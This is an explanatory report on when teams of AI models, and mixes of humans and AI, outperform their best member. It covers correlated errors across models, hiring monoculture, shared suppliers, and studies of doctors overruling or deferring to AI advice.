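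Some mixed pairs passed this test easily. The largest gains were 27.8 points on a tool-use benchmark, 16.7 on olympiad mathematics and 12.4 on medical tasks. Pairs gained almost nothing on financial questions, where the models were about equally good. On a software benchmark, one pair passed with one assignment of roles and failed when the two models swapped roles. The test accounts for cost, but a pair can pass it without meeting the best-member standard. For example, a pair that solves 55% of tasks would pass but still solve fewer than the team made only of model B.

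*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway and D'souza, 2026) found a similar pattern in long programming tasks. Teams outperformed a lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. A strong team of five identical agents scored highest, but a mixed team of 17 came within 1.4 points and cost 70% less. Cheap models worked well as planners under a strong lead agent but lowered the score when they wrote the code.

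Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. When a manager directed them, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. When they debated, they scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model. The researchers also found that strong specialists mattered more than a strong manager. The managed teams would probably have done better with more carefully chosen members. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) proposes a method for choosing members that are individually strong and behave differently from one another.

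### Does the benefit shrink as the best model improves?

In a simple vote, weaker partners become less useful as the strongest model improves. Suppose that model is right with probability P, two partners are each right with probability p, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. The vote changes the strongest model's answer only when both partners disagree with it. This helps more often than it hurts if (1 − P)p² > P(1 − p)², or

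p/(1 − p) > √[P/(1 − P)].

For the vote to improve on the strongest model, each partner must be right more than 67% of the time if the strongest model is right 80% of the time. That threshold rises to 81% if the strongest model is right 95% of the time, and to about 91% if it is right 99% of the time. Correlated errors would make improvement harder still.

Debate has a similar threshold. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assumes that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with one fixed probability and a right agent becomes wrong with another. If these are 20% and 10%, a round lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever it starts above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Agents that start at 50% gain five points, while agents that start at 80% lose four. But a better model may be harder to talk out of a right answer, which would raise the threshold.

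Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But debate between agents improved results on office work even though single agents already solved 62.9% of it, and OpenAI's models rose from 46.5% to 79% on financial analysis when they worked with a manager. The statistical evidence for the threshold was only suggestive after the researchers corrected for testing many effects at once.

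The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. A team may no longer help a better model with last year's tasks, but people will also give that model harder tasks, and it may again solve fewer than half of them. If those tasks are easy to divide into parts, a team may become useful.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B with a much more expensive 2026 frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each team costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On a formal mathematics task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team. But eight teams cost the same as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and the best result from the eight teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the five agents. At equal cost, the teams won four of eight tasks.

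Further runs of GPT-5.6 Sol helped little because its results were similar each time, whereas the best result from the Qwen teams kept improving as more teams were run. Keeping the best result requires a reliable way to recognise it, which many tasks lack. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so these wins came from repeated attempts and teamwork among copies, not from mixing models.

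## Do different AI models fail independently of each other?

A company that asks a second AI model to check the first is counting on the second to be right when the first is wrong. How often that happens depends on how accurate the models are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

Suppose each of two models fails on a share p of cases. Record each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Each model's record then has variance p(1 − p), and if the correlation between the two records is r, their covariance is r·p(1 − p). The probability that both models fail is the product of their failure rates plus this covariance:

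P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of cases. The second model then fails on 55% of the cases where the first fails, compared with 10% if the failures were independent.

| Each model fails on | Both fail, r = 0 | Both fail, r = 0.1 | Both fail, r = 0.5 |
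|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% of cases | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |

The same correlation between failures raises the rate of joint failure by a larger factor when the models are more accurate. At r = 0.5, two models that each fail on 10% of cases fail together 5.5 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For models that each fail on 1% of cases, the factor is about 50.

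Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately, using the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs rarely failed, but the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

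### The same wrong answers

AI models have more in common than those students did, since many of them learned from much the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

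The comparison with random picks somewhat exaggerates the dependence, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But the agreement matters to a user whatever its cause. If two models are both wrong on 5.5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the user gets the same wrong answer from both on 3.3% of questions. On the other 2.2%, the models disagree, which at least warns the user that one of them must be wrong.

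On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. After Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still agreed on their errors more often. Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

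*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called error consistency. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they coincide on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the score is 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, this score equals r in the formula above. The paper refines the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to every option.

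They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching architectures, such as to the state space model Mamba, may not be enough to change this. Both studies appeared in 2025, so they can't show whether the trend continued among the strongest models of 2026.

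Models are also worse at reviewing each other's work when they make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

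Differences between models were also useful in training. When a stronger model learned from a weaker model's answers, it tended to improve more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This pattern held across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, although part of it reflected differences in accuracy.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have no single right answer, 50 times each, and described 25 of the models in detail. They represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and scored how similar pairs of lists were, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for lists whose numbers are in the same proportions.

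Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked for a description of a range of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Random pairs are a weak comparison, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because they usually answer different requests. Answers to the same request, such as two descriptions of a phone case, will resemble each other however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, so a high score does not prove that two models had the same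 idea. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity.

The two teams also disagree about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found 37 different comparisons, most of them rare. About 80% of the answers used the river and 14% used the weaver, and some answers offered several comparisons. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. Users can therefore reduce some of the sameness without switching models.

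Neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows whether 25 models' answers are more alike than 25 writers' would be. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

### Which differences predict joint failure?

A company might try to avoid shared failures by choosing a second model whose answers read differently from the first model's. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether this works. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and measured how different the two models in each of the 703 pairs were. They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks and checked which pairs chose the same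 wrong answers more often than expected, after accounting for wrong options that were tempting.

They measured difference in two ways. One was the distance in meaning, as in the Hivemind study. The other used file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two answers and C(xy) is the compressed size of both joined together, the distance is

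[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined file compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8. If the answers share many patterns and the joined file compresses to 550 bytes, the distance is 0.3. This measure also depends on which characters an answer contains, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer's bytes, measured the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions did not predict.

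Among equally capable pairs, distance in meaning had no clear relation to joint failure (a rank correlation of −0.019). Greater compression distance was associated with less joint failure (−0.148), and the correlation strengthened to −0.216 when the researchers also controlled for distance in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. The excess of shared mistakes fell by about half, from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different.

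The result is promising, but a company shouldn't choose models by it yet. A correlation of −0.216 leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, greater compression distance went with slightly more joint failure (+0.101). Tieman and Markou studied only pairs and did not test whether teams chosen this way perform better. Until someone tests that, it is safer to run candidate models on the company's own past cases and count how often they fail together.

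### When a question is hard for everyone

AI models may fail on the same questions because those questions are difficult, even if the models' training has nothing in common. Similarly, two students who have never met may both miss the hardest question in an exam.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that question difficulty explains most of the overlap. The analysis is self-published, by one human author and a bot, and the public release lacks some of the data needed to reproduce it. It covers 395 models and 27,842 questions, but only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare. The median pair scored 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. Adjusting for difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018, which is practically zero. In a follow-up, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and the estimated dependence between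 model families was small, at 0.068.

Academic researchers reached a similar result on the data behind the 2025 studies. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = σ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Any correlation left over counts as excess. When the researchers let questions differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. One of the three, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

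But the adjustment can hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent of one another. As they added models from other developers, a correlation among the OpenAI models emerged. Suppose every OpenAI model misses a question because of the same gap in its training. With no other models in the data, the method attributes the misses to the question's difficulty. The gap can be identified as specific to OpenAI only if the data include other models that answer the question easily. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

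Jo and colleagues could not decide whether the Helm models share faults beyond what question difficulty explains. They concluded that some dependence in the Hugging Face data is real, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than any subject speciality. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explains why better models err more alike. Both groups may be right, because Goel and colleagues' finding concerns the trend among better models and Jo and colleagues' concerns the overall level of agreement. The 2025 papers by Kim and Goel and their colleagues appeared at a leading machine learning conference, while the work by Jo and colleagues is a preprint.

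### Why shared difficulty still matters

A second opinion is less useful when two models often fail on the same questions, whatever the reason. Suppose there are 110 questions, 90 easy and 20 hard. Both models answer every easy question correctly, and each fails on 55% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each model then fails on 11 of the 110 questions, or 10%, and both fail on 20 × 0.55² ≈ 6, or 5.5%. These are the figures for r = 0.5 at the start of this section. A statistician who adjusted for difficulty would correctly report that the models were independent, but the user would still get two wrong answers 5.5 times as often as the 1% expected from multiplying the two 10% failure rates.

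In general, if the failure rate varies from question to question and the models are independent on each one, then

P(both fail) = p² + the variance of the failure rate across questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random deviation of the single answer, which is the only part that averaging can remove.

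On any given question, separate copies' deviations from their average answer were practically uncorrelated. But the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors, so thirty copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by just 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

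Different models shared many of these errors. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after the researchers removed this trend, the models' average errors on the questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model, so mixing did not meet the best-member standard. Debate also did little to improve accuracy. It reduced the spread of the agents' answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

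Most of these models were small, and larger ones may know more of the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič also cannot tell whether the models make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text or because of something in the questions. Either way, adding another model that tends to get the same questions wrong helps little. The user needs a check that settles those questions easily, such as looking up the figure in a database or running the code.

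### When every employer uses the same algorithm

A monoculture arises when many organisations rely on the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when competing employers all adopt the same hiring algorithm, the overall quality of their hires can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

Here is a small example of how that can happen. Two companies each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and the companies choose in random order. Each company's recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An algorithm does better, ranking that applicant first 58% of the time, second 21% and third 21%.

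If both companies use the algorithm, they see the same ranking. One hires the top applicant and the other hires the runner-up, so the excellent applicant gets a job 58% + 21% = 79% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first company hires the excellent applicant half the time. When it doesn't, the second company's recruiters judge independently, and it hires that applicant 62.5% of the time. Its recruiters rank the applicant first 50% of the time, and in another 12.5% of cases the first company has already hired their first choice and the excellent applicant is next. The excellent applicant therefore gets a job 50% + 0.5 × 62.5% ≈ 81.3% of the time.

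| Method | Chance that each company hires the excellent applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| One uses the algorithm | 46.1% with the algorithm, 38.1% with recruiters | 84.3% |
| Both use the algorithm | 39.5% | 79.0% |

Each company improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Their combined result is best when one uses the algorithm and the other relies on recruiters. The loss from sharing depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than recruiters. If it ranked the excellent applicant first more than 62.5% of the time, with the rest again split evenly, two companies sharing it would do better than two relying on recruiters.

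The danger for applicants is that every employer rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

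Mixing models therefore helped a great deal, but left far more people without an interview than independent choices would have. Some applicants were presumably a poor fit, and 20 sensible firms should agree about them, so not all of the difference is error. A shared algorithm can also benefit applicants on average. In a model by Peng and Garg (2024), which Kim and colleagues discuss, about as many people find work as when firms choose independently, and the applicants every employer wants have more choice of where to work.

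### Shared suppliers

Models that make mistakes on different questions can still go down at the same time if they depend on the same infrastructure. Suppose a company reaches three backup models through one cloud provider. If each model is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be down together one millionth of the time. If the provider itself is down 0.1% of the time, the company will lose all three at least a thousand times as often.

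Tieman and Markou's own experiment shows how easily access to different models can come to depend on one service. To compare 38 varied models, they reached 29 of them through a single intermediary, OpenRouter. That was sensible for a study, because researchers can wait for a service to return, but a hospital or a payment company might not be able to.

A developer can also change or withdraw a model, and every customer that relies on it then has to adjust at once. If the model were withdrawn, a company that ran ten reviewers on it, each with a different persona, would lose all ten on the same day, while a company that used models from several developers would lose only some of its reviewers.

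Shared inputs can also make models fail together. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent. The effect was much weaker in tests with ordinary false evidence, and the results for newer models were consistent with no effect. The severe test was artificial, so it can't show how often shared inputs cause joint failures in practice. But a company that gives every model the same documents should also test what happens when those documents are wrong.

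## When does adding humans to AI, or AI to humans, help?

People learn from patients, customers and past accidents as well as from text, so they may correctly answer some questions that several AI models all get wrong. A *hybrid group*, in which humans and AI both contribute to the result, could use this difference. In most experiments so far, AI has improved people's work, but the two together have done worse than whichever was better alone.

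### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

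| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments, an AI that was 73% accurate advised people on three tasks. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90% with its help, more than either achieved alone, but people who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better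 at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older than today's chatbots and did not generate text. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss was no longer detectable when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests that the problem has not disappeared. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

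The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In both reviews, the comparison also slightly favours the lone performer, because the better of two scores is partly luck. AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. That review included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so the strongest models of 2026 are probably missing.

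In the 2026 review, AI helped people most when it was stronger than they were, which suggests that much of the help came from the AI's ability. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers from the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people without feedback have little chance to discover the error.

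### When should a person overrule the AI?

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when this arrangement beats both parties. If the person never changes an answer on which both agree, then

accuracy of the final decision − accuracy of the AI = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it.

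To beat the AI on yes-or-no questions, a person must be right more than half the time when they overrule it. To beat their own first judgement as well, they must also be right more than half the time when they switch to the AI's answer.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies, five of which used simulated AI systems. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first diagnoses and the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors' first diagnoses, and the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two.

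In those four studies, doctors seem to have failed to beat the AI because they overruled it too often when it was right. By Campagner and colleagues' count, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice 1,339 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion only 169 times. The researchers call the failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but doctors kept their diagnosis 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

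### Keeping the judgements separate

A company can combine human and AI judgments without asking people to evaluate the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

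The averages for cases of disagreement show where the gain came from. The last column adds what would have happened if the AI had always won:

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Final answer right, AI as adviser | Final answer right, second person breaks the tie | Final answer right, AI always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% | 100% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% | 0% |
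| Right answers from these disagreements, as a share of all cases | | 17.5% | 21% | 21% |

The tie-breaker recovered many correct AI answers that people had rejected as advice. On these rounded averages, the procedure did no better than following the AI every time, though it did beat the AI alone on some datasets. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, perhaps because those cases were hard for people too. The procedure also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

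The procedure is a majority vote among one AI and two people. Like a vote among models, it improves on a strong AI only if the weaker voters aren't too far behind.

### Doctors and models that miss different diseases

Medical diagnosis provides the strongest evidence that a hybrid group can beat its best member. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians from an online platform. They gave the same cases to five models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Each physician or model could rank several possible diseases.

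A program matched different names for the same disease and then combined the lists. A disease ranked r-th on a list got 1/r points, multiplied by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases. Suppose a physician with weight 1 lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second, while a model with weight 1.2 lists heart failure first and a lung clot second. The lung clot gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, heart failure gets 1.2 and pneumonia gets 0.5, so the lung clot ranks first on the combined list.

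Four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Even so, adding one physician improved every model, as well as the five models combined. Groups of several physicians did better still, and mixed groups outperformed groups made up only of physicians or only of models.

Combining physicians and models helped because they missed different diseases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Because there are more than 80,000 disorders to choose from, a mixed group's wrong answers tend to be spread across many disorders, while points accumulate for the correct one.

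The physicians never saw the models' answers, so the study tested pooled answers rather than teamwork. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit for real clinics, partly because editors selected the cases and may have left out many routine ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best one gained least from an added physician, so a 2026 model would probably gain less.

### Can a much weaker person still add anything?

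The answer for numerical estimates follows from the averaging formula if the weights can differ. Let σ_A be the typical size (standard deviation) of the AI's error, σ_H that of the human's, and r the correlation between the errors. Assume that neither is biased. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)rσ_Aσ_H.

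This is smallest when

w = (σ_A² − rσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2rσ_Aσ_H),

and its value is then

σ_A²σ_H²(1 − r²) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2rσ_Aσ_H).

Suppose the AI's typical error is 1, the human's is 3, and the correlation between their errors is r = 0.1. The human's estimate should get a weight of 0.7/9.4, or about 7%, which reduces the error variance from 1 to about 0.95. A plain average would increase it to 2.65. The human's less accurate estimate therefore helps a little, but only if it gets very little weight.

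A stronger party gains from a weaker one only if r is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 1/3 here. Above that ratio, the best weight for the human is negative, so the AI's estimate should move *away* from the human's. This could help in principle, but few companies would know r precisely enough to risk it.

The gain shrinks as the AI improves. Here the human's typical error stays at 3 and r stays at 0.1:

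| AI's typical error | Variance, AI alone | Best weight for the human | Variance, best weighting | Reduction | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 50% | 4.95 | 45% | 4.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 29% | 3.02 | 24% | 3.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 0.95 | 5% | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.249 | 0.4% | 2.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.09 | None | 2.32 |

People often don't know how accurate an AI is on a new kind of question. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can still be sure that using the AI will improve their own forecast. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the AI's predictions have some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be more accurate or the person less so. In data from forecasting and social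 science, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. In its model, the person and the AI together outperform either one alone only when the AI's ability falls within a certain range. With a weak AI, the pair can do worse than the person alone, and a very strong AI does better without the person. The range narrows as their information overlaps more.

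These results assume the person gets the same weight in every case. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can contribute much more by stepping in only when they know something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI forecasts a shop's sales with an average squared error of 0.5 on 19 days out of 20, and 10.5 on the twentieth, when a street festival or a closed road disrupts sales. Its average over all days is 1. If the manager knows about these events and forecasts those days with a squared error of 1, using her forecasts on just those days cuts the overall average to 0.525. Her accuracy on ordinary days doesn't matter, because the shop uses the AI's forecasts then.

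### When people copy the AI

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI answers that one should have rejected. It makes people's errors more like the AI's, which raises r. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a reviewer, working independently, is wrong on 20%. Both are then wrong on 10% × 20% = 2% of cases. If the reviewer gets busy and accepts the AI's answer unchecked in half of the cases, both are wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The reviewer's own error rate falls from 20% to 15%, so a manager who tracks only the reviewer's accuracy would see an improvement, even though three times as many AI errors now get past the reviewer.

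In one of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, 21 specialists examined video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time. Their final decisions still beat both the specialists alone and the AI alone, because they accepted even more of its useful corrections. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians sometimes abandoned correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones. The AI helped them most with extremely rare diseases, where physicians working alone did worst and were presumably least able to check its advice.

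AI help can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who used AI while diagnosing were more accurate, and their remaining errors overlapped less. A score for shared errors was 25.7 with AI, compared with 47.1 without it, and majority voting among participants improved accuracy more when they used AI. This may be because the AI corrected mistakes that many people would otherwise have made. The score covers only errors that people share with one another, so it can't show how well they would catch the AI's own mistakes.

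A company can detect when people copy the AI by asking them to record their own answer before they see the AI's. It can then count how often they switch to the AI's answer and how often the switch is right.

### A little randomness in the right place

An AI agent can also help a group without knowing more than its members. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports on 230 games with 4,000 people. In each game, players in a network of 20 positions had five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours matched. They could see only their neighbours' colours. In most games, three simple bots took the place of three people.

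Groups often got stuck. If a player has the same colour as one neighbour, and other neighbours already use the remaining two colours, changing colour only creates a clash with a different neighbour. Someone has to make things worse temporarily before the group can solve the puzzle.

The bots normally picked whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots in the best-connected positions, the least connected ones, or at random. Of the nine combinations, only bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions helped significantly. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups of people alone, and the median time fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds.

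Central bots that never acted randomly prolonged the clashes that no single player could fix, while those that acted randomly 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. Bots that did so 10% of the time also changed how people played with one another, which reduced clashes even between people with no link to a bot. The bots still helped when people knew what they were. The experiment shows that adding bots can help people, but Shirado and Christakis did not test a network made up only of bots, so it does not show whether adding people would help bots.

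In a later experiment, Shirado and Christakis (2020, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*) had bots influence who was connected to whom in a game about contributing to a common fund. The cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, a better result than the other bot strategies they tried produced.

### How many AI agents, and where?

These successes may not hold as the share of AI in a group grows. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on networks of people, AI agents or both. It predicts that performance will rise when a group adds a few well-placed AI agents, and fall when people become the minority and lose trust and a shared understanding of the work. The evidence for the rise and the fall comes from different studies, so varying the share of AI in a single task would be a much better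 test.

Hemmatian and colleagues also offer several conjectures about position in a network. An AI agent at the centre passes on information faster than a person could, so the group may agree too early on a hard problem. A person at the centre is slower but more likely to notice that something is odd. The colouring game results are partly consistent with these conjectures, since central bots with no randomness kept groups stuck for longer.

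The right role for a person depends on what is likely to go wrong. A *gatekeeper* decides what information enters and leaves a group of AI agents, while a *supervisor* checks what the agents produce. If the main danger is that errors will spread, Hemmatian and colleagues expect a gatekeeper to do little good.

Supervision becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A person who can properly check 40 reports a day can supervise five agents that each write eight. Twenty agents would write 160 reports, and three-quarters would go unchecked unless the person spent less time on each. The AI could select the reports that need attention, but the person will never see the worst ones if the AI is confidently wrong about them.

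### Reasons other than accuracy

Accountability is one reason to involve people even if they add nothing to accuracy. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Where a person must be involved, people with AI need only do better than people alone, and on average they do. But a doctor who signs off hundreds of AI diagnoses without time to read them can be held responsible without preventing any mistakes.

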